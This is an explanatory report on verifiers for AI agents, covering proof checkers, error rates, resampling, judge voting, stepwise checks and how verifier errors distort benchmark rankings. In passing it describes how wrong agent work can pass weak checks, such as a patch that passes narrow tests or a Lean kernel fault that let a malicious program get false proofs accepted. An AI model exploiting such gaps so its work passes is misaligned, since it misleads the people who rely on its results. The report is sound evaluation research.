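# Verifiers for AI Agents: How They Are Built and Validated, How Accurate They Must Be, and How Development Use Differs from Runtime Use

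## What a verifier does, how it errs and when it is used

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a goal, calls software tools such as a code editor or a booking system, reads the results and continues until it, or the software around it, decides the job is done. A verifier is anything that judges the agent's work correct or incorrect, or scores how likely it is to be correct. It may be a program, a second language model or a person. Developers use verifiers to measure whether an agent is improving, and companies that deploy agents use them to decide which results to accept. Almost all verifiers make mistakes, so accepted work may still be wrong. The probability that it is correct depends on both the agent and the verifier, and a table of four numbers is enough to calculate it.

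### Two tasks and the terms they need

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, uses this bug as an example. The agent reads the login code and submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the source files. The patch is a *candidate*, one attempt at a task that a verifier will judge. The *trajectory* is the full record of the attempt, including every file the agent opened, every command it ran and every result it received. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its loop and decides when it has finished.

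An obvious verifier for the patch is a set of tests. One test checks that the website rejects a login with an empty password, and the website's older tests check whether the patch broke anything else. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from reported problems in popular Python projects, likewise accepts a patch only if it makes the failing tests pass and leaves the others passing.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a booking. The agent may reply that it has done so, but its message is poor evidence that the booking was cancelled in the company's database. A verifier should therefore query the database. Anthropic likewise treats the outcome for a flight-booking agent as whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent tells the customer. The verifier should also check other records, because an agent that cancelled all of the customer's bookings would pass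 a check of the requested cancellation alone.

Terms vary by source. Anthropic's guide uses "grader" for verifier, "trial" for attempt and "transcript" for trajectory. Much of the research literature uses "judge" for a language model used as a verifier.

The word "verification" is used even more loosely. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, note that writers on agents use it for self-critique, confidence estimation, reranking and formal proof, among other things. They use it only for a check by a separate component whose verdict binds the agent. The NeurIPS 2026 workshop *Who Verifies the Agents?* describes the problem of verification as determining whether a change to an agent is a genuine improvement. From here on, this report uses "verify" to mean judging whether particular work is correct, regardless of who or what does the judging and whether the verdict is binding. Deciding whether a new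 version of an agent is better then requires adding up many such judgements.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes verifiers from rankers, though it notes that people sometimes call rankers verifiers too. A ranker picks the best of several candidates, while a verifier accepts or rejects each one independently against a standard of correctness. The difference matters most when every candidate is bad. Given five wrong patches, a ranker still returns one of them, whereas a verifier can reject all five, and the harness can then request a sixth or stop. A scoring model can do either job. It ranks if the harness takes the highest score, and it accepts or rejects if the harness sets a threshold.

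### Proof checkers and imperfect verifiers

A proof checker is the nearest thing to a perfect verifier. In Lean, a widely used example, a person or an AI writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel checks the proof against fixed logical rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that even if a model hallucinates nonsense, the checker will reject the invalid proof. Stroebl and colleagues call such a checker an oracle verifier because it never accepts wrong work. It may fail to accept some correct work, for instance by running out of time, but that usually requires only another attempt.

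Even a proof checker can accept a false statement if its software has a fault. A July 2026 release note from Lean (2026) described a kernel fault that could let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, including a false one. The developers fixed the fault in that release, and a second, independently written checker did not have it.

Anyone who lets an AI agent submit proofs also has to protect the environment the kernel runs in. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom run the agent in one sealed container and check its proof in another with a program called Comparator. Comparator requires the theorem to be identical to a trusted copy, allows no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and replays the whole proof through the kernel from scratch. Users then have to trust only the kernel,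 Comparator and its sandbox, though the July fault could get past Comparator as well.

Most agent tasks have no proof checker, and the other verifiers are imperfect. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They produce the same result every time, but Afoud and Wu note that fixed checks like these pass any error they do not test for. For example, the login test above would pass a patch that rejects an empty password but accepts a single space.

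Tests also reject good work. When Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was first tested on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers, it scored 42%. A researcher found, among other faults, that the grading marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. On another benchmark, the same model found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the benchmark counted the attempt as a failure.

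Language models can judge work that no test covers, such as the tone of a reply or the completeness of a summary, often against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Their verdicts can change from one run to the next. In its guide, Anthropic advises calibrating the models closely against human experts and treats human review as the standard for the other methods. But human review is slow and expensive, and people disagree. For *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on checking agents, three of the researchers independently sorted the same 37 papers into relevant and irrelevant ones, and all three agreed on 32.

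### What a proof leaves open

A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles, but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would soon be discovered, because no proof of a false statement would compile. An error that leaves the statement true but weaker than intended, or different from it, is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass.

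Such gaps are common enough to matter. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. Ambiguous wording also causes trouble. One Erdős problem depended on the meaning of "density", which has several mathematical definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and that the problem is still open under a third. For their own benchmark, Bloom reviewed every statement that software had translated into Lean.

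The same limit applies to proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, roughly that the programs do not crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only specified entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled chip and operating system. The guarantee is valuable, but an image decoder could satisfy it and still get every colour wrong.

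Kleppmann expects that as proofs become automatic, the hard part will be defining the specification correctly. The evidence so far on whether models can do this is discouraging. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models translated plain-language tasks into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations kept the intended meaning. A valid proof based on an incorrect translation would not show that the system does what was intended.

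### The four numbers

Take an agent that gets 30% of its attempts right, and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work. Over 100 attempts the counts come out like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, which here is 27 of 30, or 90%. The other three correct candidates are *false rejections*. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, which here is 7 of 70, or 10%.

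*Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Here it is 27 of 34, or 79%, so about one in five accepted candidates is wrong. That share is higher than the 10% FPR because it is measured only among the 34 accepted candidates, which are the ones the user sees. The FPR is the share of all 70 wrong candidates that the verifier accepts.

TPR and FPR describe the verifier's behaviour on correct and on wrong work separately, so they do not change merely because the mix changes. Precision does. Give the same verifier an agent that is right only 5% of the time, and out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 45 correct candidates and 95 wrong ones. Precision falls to 32%. (In practice the two rates can also shift from one agent to another, if the second agent makes mistakes that are harder to spot.)

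*Youden's index*, or J, is TPR minus FPR, which here is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong work equally often has a J of 0.

The verifier in the table gives the right verdict 90 times out of 100, so its accuracy is 90%. By itself that figure says little, because very different verifiers share it. All three of these are 90% accurate on the same 100 attempts:

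| Verifier | Correct work accepted (of 30) | Wrong work accepted (of 70) | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 27 | 7 | 79% | 0.80 |
| Strict | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Lenient | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.86 |

The strict verifier rejects a third of the good work but accepts no bad work. The lenient one accepts all the good work and has the highest J, but a quarter of what it accepts is wrong. A company that cancels bookings would probably prefer the strict one. A verifier can also have high accuracy without distinguishing good work from bad. If an agent is right 10% of the time, a program that rejects every candidate is 90% accurate, with a J of 0.

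This happens with real judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges that looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The first caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while the second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second was more accurate, 90% against 85%, but its J was lower, 0.49 against 0.61. Flagging nothing would have been more accurate than either, at just under 92%. The researchers favour J for choosing a judge that will compare models with one another. Other uses may call for a different measure, such as precision, on which the second judge scored higher.

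Many studies report a different figure, *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Dantas and colleagues' sorting exercise, two of the researchers agreed on 33 of 37 papers, or 89%, but their kappa was 0.77 because, given how often each of them included papers, they would have agreed on about half by chance. A high kappa does not show that either judge is right, since both may make the same mistake, and Collot and colleagues warn that kappa can fall towards zero when one of the two verdicts is rare.

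### In development and at work

*Design-time use* means using a verifier while developing an agent, to measure the agent's performance, choose between versions, filter data or give training reward. A team might run two versions of its coding agent on the same 100 bugs and keep the one whose patches the verifier accepts more often. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives such tests two purposes, to ensure progress and to guard against regressions. No customer depends on any single verdict, and the developers can prepare tasks with known solutions in advance.

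*Runtime use* means using a verifier while the agent does real work, to accept, reject, retry or repair that work. Suppose the booking agent reports that it has cancelled a reservation, but the harness queries the database and finds the reservation still there. The harness can send the agent back to try again or pass the case to an employee. There is no prepared answer to compare with, and the verdict determines what happens to one customer. The same program can be used in development and at runtime, but its mistakes have different consequences in each. Even if the agent retries until the verifier accepts, the verifier's false positives limit the share of work that is correct.

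At runtime, a check can happen before an action, during the run or after the run ends. Before the agent cancels a booking, the harness can confirm that the booking number belongs to the customer who asked. During the run, it can check intermediate results. Afoud and Wu propose checking what each step returns and whether the assembled pieces fit together before checking the final answer. After the run, the harness can query the database.

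Dantas and colleagues sort the research in a similar way. Of the 38 studies in their survey, 15 have the verifier check a plan before the agent carries out any of it, 8 have it check each action as the agent proposes it, and 6 have it examine the record afterwards. They use "runtime verification" only for the second kind, whereas runtime use in the sense above can involve a check at any of these points, as long as the agent is doing real work.

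Checking an action before the agent takes it can prevent harm, but the verifier can then judge only what the agent intends to do. Checking afterward lets the verifier examine the result, though possibly too late to prevent harm. How much harm a late check allows depends on the task. A finished patch is still a proposal, so if the tests fail, the team discards it and loses only the computing time. A cancellation takes effect at once, so if a later check finds that the agent cancelled the wrong booking, the airline may already have sold the seat to someone else.

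## Calculations: how accurate a verifier must be for reliable results

A rejected patch wastes only computing time, so the harness can have the coding agent write new patches until one passes the tests, which is called *resampling*. Each new attempt may produce a correct patch, but it may also produce a wrong one that passes. The outcome depends on the share of attempts that the agent gets right (p) and on the verifier's TPR (t) and FPR (f).

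### Retrying until the verifier accepts

On any one try, the probability that the agent produces correct work and the verifier accepts it is tp. The probability that the agent produces wrong work and the verifier accepts it is f(1 − p). In the running example p is 0.3, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so these come to 27% and 7%. In the other 66% of cases the verifier rejects the work and the agent tries again. If the harness allows N tries and returns the first candidate that the verifier accepts, the probability that it returns correct work is:

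[tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))ᴺ]

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula on the assumption that repeated tries at the same task are independent.

The part before the multiplication sign is precision, which is 27/34, or 79%, as in the earlier table. The part after the sign is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the N tries. The chance that it rejects a single try is 1 − tp − f(1 − p), and raising that to the power N gives the chance that it rejects every try. More tries bring the second part close to 1 but do not change precision.

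| Tries allowed | Harness returns correct work | Harness returns wrong work | Harness returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 2 | 45% | 12% | 44% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Ten tries give about 78%, and no number of tries gives more than 79%. With two tries, most failures are cases where the harness has nothing to return, so the team knows about them. With ten, nearly every failure is a wrong patch that passed, which looks like a success.

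*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the harness needs 1/(tp + f(1 − p)) tries on average for the verifier to accept one, which is 2.9 tries in the example. The paper also connects the ceiling to Youden's index, J. If nothing restricts which of the agent's possible answers the method may favour, it follows from this result that precision equals p + p(1 − p)J / (tp + f(1 − p)). When J is 0, resampling does no better than a single unchecked attempt (J = 0 is also a threshold in training, discussed later). Precision also depends on the acceptance rate, which is the denominator. This is why the lenient verifier in the earlier table, which needs 2.5 tries on average, had a higher J but lower precision than the strict one, which needs five.

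These calculations assume a single task, or many equally hard ones, but real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent is right 55% of the time on half its tasks and 5% of the time on the rest. It is right 30% of the time overall, and 79% of the candidates accepted on the first try are still correct. But most of the easy tasks have an accepted candidate after a try or two, so later tries are mostly on the hard ones. By the fifth try, only 46% of newly accepted candidates are correct. With unlimited tries, 62% of all accepted candidates are correct, compared with 79% if the tasks were equally hard. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in recorded samples from coding models. Wrong acceptances became more common as the number of tries grew, even though the tries were independent, because the tasks still unsolved were harder.

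### The false positive rate that a target requires

The arithmetic is easier in odds, the ratio of correct work to wrong work. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by t/f. The agent in the example starts at 3 to 7, and the verifier multiplies that by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving 27 to 7, or 79% as before. A precision of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so this agent needs a verifier that multiplies the odds by 231.

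Solving for f gives the largest FPR that still reaches a target precision q:

f = tp(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

With a TPR of 90%, the largest permissible FPRs are:

| Agent right | 95% precision | 99% precision | 99.9% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.25% | 0.048% | 0.0047% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 0.39% | 0.039% |
| 70% | 11% | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 43% | 8.2% | 0.81% |

How accurate a verifier must be therefore depends on how often the agent is right and how precise the results must be. A false positive rate (FPR) of 8% is low enough for 99% precision if the agent is right 90% of the time, but about twenty times too high if it is right 30% of the time. Each additional nine in the target precision, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the permissible FPR by roughly a factor of ten. Rates this low are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an FPR is below 0.039%, a team would have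 to test the verifier on nearly 8,000 wrong candidates and find that it accepts none.

The TPR affects precision much less than the FPR does. If the example's verifier accepted all correct work instead of 90%, the ceiling would rise from 79% to 81%, whereas halving the FPR would raise it to 89%. So when more tries are easy to make, it often makes sense to tighten a verifier even if it then rejects more good work. Tightening raises precision only if the FPR falls by a larger factor than the TPR, since the ratio of TPR to FPR multiplies the odds.

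The table assumes that the verifier's FPR doesn't depend on the agent, which probably makes its requirement too loose for strong agents. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the same fixed tests more often than wrong programs from weaker ones. A stronger agent is correct more often before verification, but a team that upgrades its agent should measure the FPR again before relying on the looser requirement in the table.

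### What a wrong acceptance costs

Whether 79% is good enough depends on what happens to the other 21%. Let a correct accepted result be worth 1, a wrong one cost c, and a rejection be worth nothing. Accepting a candidate with precision q then yields q − c(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if

q > c / (1 + c)

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, precision must exceed 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, just above the running example's 79%. Suppose each correct cancellation by the booking agent saves an employee five minutes, and sorting out a wrong one takes an hour. Then c is 12 and the threshold is 92%. At 79% precision, employees would spend less time if they handled every cancellation themselves.

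Stated in odds, the rule is that the harness should accept a candidate only if the odds that it is correct exceed c. The same rule determines when to stop retrying. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the odds that a newly accepted candidate is correct are 3.9 on the first try, 2.6 on the second, 1.7 on the third, 1.2 on the fourth and 0.9 on the fifth. If c is 1, the harness should stop after the fourth try. If c is 2, it should stop after the second, and if c is 4, it should not use the agent at all. The calculation sets the price of computing to zero, so these limits do not depend on it.

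Stroebl and colleagues reached similar conclusions with measured values. They modelled Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the short programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. It got 87% of attempts right on 58% of the problems and 13% right on the rest. The tests accepted all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. For error penalties between 0.7 and 2, the best number of tries was never more than three. At a penalty of ten, it was zero for almost every model they examined. When they replayed samples from four models with a penalty of four, the best number was five or fewer. The decline was much more gradual for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why, so these numbers are a poor guide for a new agent. The stopping rule still applies, provided the team can estimate precision separately for each try.

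### More judges on each candidate

If one verifier is not accurate enough, a team can use several and return a candidate only if all of them accept it. Under Aksu's law, each added verifier again multiplies the odds that an accepted candidate is correct, as long as the verifiers' errors are independent. Two verifiers like the one in the example would raise precision from 79% to 97%, and three would raise it to 99.7%. The three together would accept 73% of correct work, so the harness would need only about 4.6 tries instead of 2.9.

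Checks may not err independently. Three language models that read the login patch may all miss that it accepts a single space as a password, because the mistake is easy to miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates what happens when some wrong candidates pass more easily than others. In its example, the agent is right half the time. Each check accepts all correct work and an average of 30% of wrong work, and the verdicts of any two checks on the same wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3.

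| Checks that must all accept | Precision if errors are independent | Precision with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the true failure rate is about 20 times the rate predicted by assuming the checks are independent, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. This happens because the wrong candidates that remain after four checks are mostly ones that this kind of verifier tends to accept, so a fifth check of the same kind removes few of them.

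If some wrong candidates pass every check, adding more checks can raise precision only up to a limit. Let b be the share of wrong candidates that every verifier in the group accepts. Precision can't exceed p / (p + (1 − p)b), even if the verifiers reject no correct work. If half of the wrong work accepted in the running example passes every verifier, b is 5% and no number of checks takes precision above 90%. Han's remedy is to use a different kind of check, such as a model from another family or a tool that runs the code. A test that submits a single space would catch the patch that all three readers missed.

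Extra checks can even make results worse. A verifier tends to reject correct work that is unusual, so repeated checks gradually remove good candidates as well as bad ones. Another check helps only if it accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones among those that have passed so far. In Han's example, a single check accepts correct work 2.2 times as often as wrong work, yet precision falls towards zero with enough checks.

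Many teams let judges vote instead, and accept whatever the majority accepts. For this case Iyengar gives an exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the TPR and FPR of one judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k judges. When the harness can retry freely, the majority has lower precision than the single judge if and only if

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Voting lowers precision when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. In one example, an agent is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough that any given judge accepts them with probability 75%, and the others pass only 5% of the time. All judges accept the same 90% of its correct answers and reject the other 10%. One judge then has an FPR of 47%. A very large panel accepts every plausible wrong answer, because most of its members do, and rejects the other wrong answers, so its FPR is 60%. The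 TPR stays at 90%, so precision drops from 56% to 50%.

Voting can improve precision even when it raises the FPR. If any one judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting each correct answer, a large panel accepts all of them. The TPR then rises from 60% to 100%, proportionally more than the FPR, so precision improves from 46% to 53%.

Both situations occur with real judges. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models on answers to two benchmarks and compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, using nine calls raised acceptances of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by 3%. A third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges. The pooled figures only just meet the condition, and average per-task precision hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science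 questions, wrong acceptances fell by a quarter while correct ones rose by 7%, so voting clearly helped. Before paying for a panel, a team can find out which case applies by collecting several verdicts on a sample of its own agent's work with known answers.

### Choosing the highest score

When the harness uses a scoring model to rank a fixed number of candidates, the limit on success is the precision at the very top of the score scale, rather than the precision above an acceptance threshold. As the number of candidates grows, the winner comes from higher on the scale, and Iyengar proves that the success rate converges to the precision at the top.

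Suppose a scoring model matches the running example at its usual threshold, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and gives 30% of correct candidates a score in the top band. If only 0.5% of wrong candidates score in that band, 96% of the candidates in it are correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten candidates then succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 78% for taking the first acceptable one, and the success rate rises towards 96% with more candidates. If instead 5% of wrong candidates reach the top band, perhaps because the model scores long, confident explanations too highly, only 72% of the candidates in it are correct. The success rate then peaks at about 74% with eleven candidates and falls slightly with more.

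The two cases have the same TPR and FPR, so the team has to look at what the scorer ranks highest to tell which one applies. In Iyengar's data, selecting by one combined score gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, well above the rate for selection by judges. On GPQA, it did so only about 43% of the time, below the rate for a single judge. Since a ranker never rejects every candidate, the harness still needs a minimum score if errors would have serious consequences.

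### Many steps in a row

So far the verifier has judged finished work. In a long task, one wrong step can spoil everything after it. If all n steps must be right and their errors are independent, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ, where p is now the accuracy of a single step. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the example of ten steps at 95% accuracy, which succeed about 60% of the time. One hundred steps at 99% succeed only 37% of the time. If the errors are not independent, Aksu's bounds show only that the success rate for the hundred steps lies between 0% and 99%.

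Suppose the example's verifier checks each step before the agent moves on, and the agent redoes any step the verifier rejects. Each step starts with odds of 99 to 1 of being correct, and acceptance multiplies those odds by nine to 891 to 1, so about 0.11% of accepted steps are wrong. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that a chain checked in this way fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the share of accepted steps that are wrong and n is the number of steps. For one hundred steps, that probability is about 11%, so the task succeeds about 89% of the time. This takes only around 112 attempts and as many checks.

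The verifier that could not raise precision above 79% for an agent with a 30% success rate is therefore quite useful when nearly every step is right. It also helps more when it checks each step than when it checks only the finished task. If it checked only the finished task, with the same TPR and FPR, and the agent started over after each rejection, precision would be 84% and the agent would carry out about 255 steps on average. Even the 89% success rate from checking each step may be too low. For the hundred-step task to succeed 99% of the time, the FPR on each step would have to be about 0.9%.

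If checks use a lot of resources, the agent can save its state at intervals and return to the last good checkpoint when a check fails. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a perfect verifier, the best interval is close to √(c/p) steps, where c is the resources used by a check relative to those used by one step, and p is the error rate per step. If a check uses as many resources as one step and the error rate is 1%, the best interval is about ten steps.

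The researchers tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right; the forecast was 45%. A rule fixed in advance then selected a check every four steps, and with those checks 99 of 100 new chains came out right, at almost exactly the predicted cost. The check was a program that made no mistakes, which is a large advantage. Error rates also varied sharply between steps, so the model was not well described by a single error rate applied independently to every step, even though the forecasts held up.

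The 89% figure also assumes that retries are independent. An agent that misreads a step may make the same mistake on every retry, and the verifier may have the same trouble spotting it each time. The figure further assumes that a rejected step has no lasting effect, so for steps such as cancelling a booking, it holds only if the verifier checks the step before the agent carries it out.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* also models an agent that repairs a rejected step instead of redoing it from scratch. In this case, checking raises reliability only if the agent fixes more errors than it introduces by revising correct steps. The verifier in the example catches 90% of wrong steps and flags 10% of correct ones. But when the agent gets 99% of steps right, correct steps are 99 times as common as wrong ones, so the verifier flags eleven correct steps for every wrong one. Even if the agent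 fixes every flagged error, it must damage fewer than one in eleven of the correct steps it revises. If it damaged one in ten, the hundred-step task would succeed 33% of the time, compared with 37% without any checks. The section on runtime experiments returns to false alarms over a whole run.

### Voting through a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got much further without a separate judge of correctness. They had a model answer each step several times and kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers happen to agree with one another (the worst case), the winning answer is right with probability

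pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and a task of s steps succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

This vote raises the odds of correctness to the power k, the required lead, whereas a verifier multiplies them. At 99% accuracy per step, a lead of two votes turns odds of 99 to 1 into 9,801 to 1. A task of one hundred steps then succeeds 99% of the time, using about two samples per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible. Zhao and colleagues prove that, on the hardest tasks of this kind, no method that samples step by step without a signal of correctness can avoid some such growth. A perfect verifier at each step would remove this growth.

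Meyerson and colleagues tested their system on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model that made errors on the order of once per thousand steps. At that rate an unaided run would almost certainly fail within a few thousand moves. They calculated from their formula that a lead of three votes would be enough, and the system completed all the moves without an error.

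The result holds only under conditions that most agent tasks do not meet. In the formula's worst case, where all wrong answers agree, the model must be right more than half the time on each step, because otherwise voting amplifies its errors. For the 30% agent in the running example, requiring a lead of three votes would then reduce the chance of a correct answer to 7%. The steps must also be small and known in advance. Each call in the experiment received the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy for the puzzle, so the model only had to carry out instructions. The researchers say they did not test whether it could devise a plan.

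Errors must also be largely independent from one sample to the next. In a trial that ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because these responses often reflected confused reasoning. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

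Finally, the harness must detect when two answers are equivalent. This is easy for a move in a puzzle, where the experiment required an exact match. But two correct patches for the login bug could differ in almost every line, and a vote based on exact matches would count them as different answers.

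## Calculations: the same verifier in development and at runtime

When an agent succeeds on 30% of its tries, the running example's verifier cannot raise the precision of accepted work above 79%, however many tries the harness allows. A development team can still use the verifier to find out which of two agents is better. The team only needs the share of each agent's candidates that the verifier accepts, and can correct those shares for the verifier's known error rates. This works if the verifier has the same error rates on both agents' work.

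### Measuring an agent

Suppose the team reports the share of accepted candidates as the agent's score. With p, t and f as before, and J = t − f, the expected score is

score = tp + f(1 − p) = f + Jp

An agent that gets everything wrong therefore scores f, and each extra point of true success adds J points to the score.

| Agent truly right | 0% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
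| Score | 10% | 34% | 42% | 50% | 82% | 90% |

Agents that are right 30% and 40% of the time score 34% and 42%. The better agent still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to eight. A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance, so the team needs about 1.6 times as many tasks as it would with a perfect verifier.

Weak agents score too high and strong ones too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error switches from too high to too low when the agent's true success rate is f / (f + 1 − t), which is 50% here. In the paper's example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f), so this point is 75%. An agent that was never right would score 30% with that judge.

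If the team knows t and f, it can recover the true rate:

p = (score − f) / (t − f)

A score of 42% gives 0.32/0.8, or 40%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

To estimate t and f, the team needs a calibration set, a sample of candidates that people have labelled correct or wrong. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample. With 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates in the set, the interval for the 30% agent extends about six percentage points either way, even with unlimited test tasks. For an agent this weak, uncertainty in f matters more than uncertainty in t, so the team should label more wrong candidates than correct ones.

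### When the weaker agent scores higher

Suppose the agent that is right 30% of the time makes more plausible mistakes than the better agent, and the verifier accepts 25% of them instead of 10%. The weaker agent's score is then 27% + 17.5% = 44.5%, which is higher than the better agent's 42%. The order reverses when the verifier accepts more than about 21% of the weaker agent's wrong work. Testing on more tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong order.

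Applying the same correction to both agents does not help. With t = 90% and f = 10%, the corrected figures are 43% and 40%. The correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by J, so it keeps their order and widens any false gap.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case with two small language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

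Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. The PPI++ method did better. It starts from the share of a model's labelled answers that are correct and uses the judge only to refine that estimate, so if the judge is useless, it relies only on the human labels. It put Gemma ahead, though by 14 to 15 points.

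Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a shared correction. This check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into an apparent deficit of six to nine points.

Rankings of agents also change with the verifier. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reanalysed 1,302 trajectories from four web-browsing agents. Human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first. In coding, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, which rejected about one in five patches that had passed the original tests. The leading agent lost 16.6 points and fell to fifth, while the runner-up lost 12 and moved up to first.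 Some of the new tests may reject correct patches, although the researchers tried to loosen tests that were tied to one particular solution. *UTBoost* (2025) earlier changed 11 of 45 rankings on the same benchmark by adding tests and repairing the program that reads their results.

By the experts' labels, these agents were already close, with Claude succeeding 33.9% of the time and GPT-4o 32.8%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) notes that the top two entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of 500 tasks and six more came within 14 tasks of them, too close to rank even if every task were sound. Verifier errors are less likely to reverse larger differences. To score above an agent that is right 50% of the time, the 30% agent would need the verifier to accept more than 33% of its wrong work, over three times the usual rate.

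### Accepting one piece of work

At runtime, the same verifier determines whether an individual customer's cancellation goes through. Of 1,000 cancellations that it accepts from the 30% agent, about 206 will be wrong. The company can predict that number quite well, but it does not know which cancellations are wrong, and the 794 correct ones do not help a customer whose flight was cancelled by mistake.

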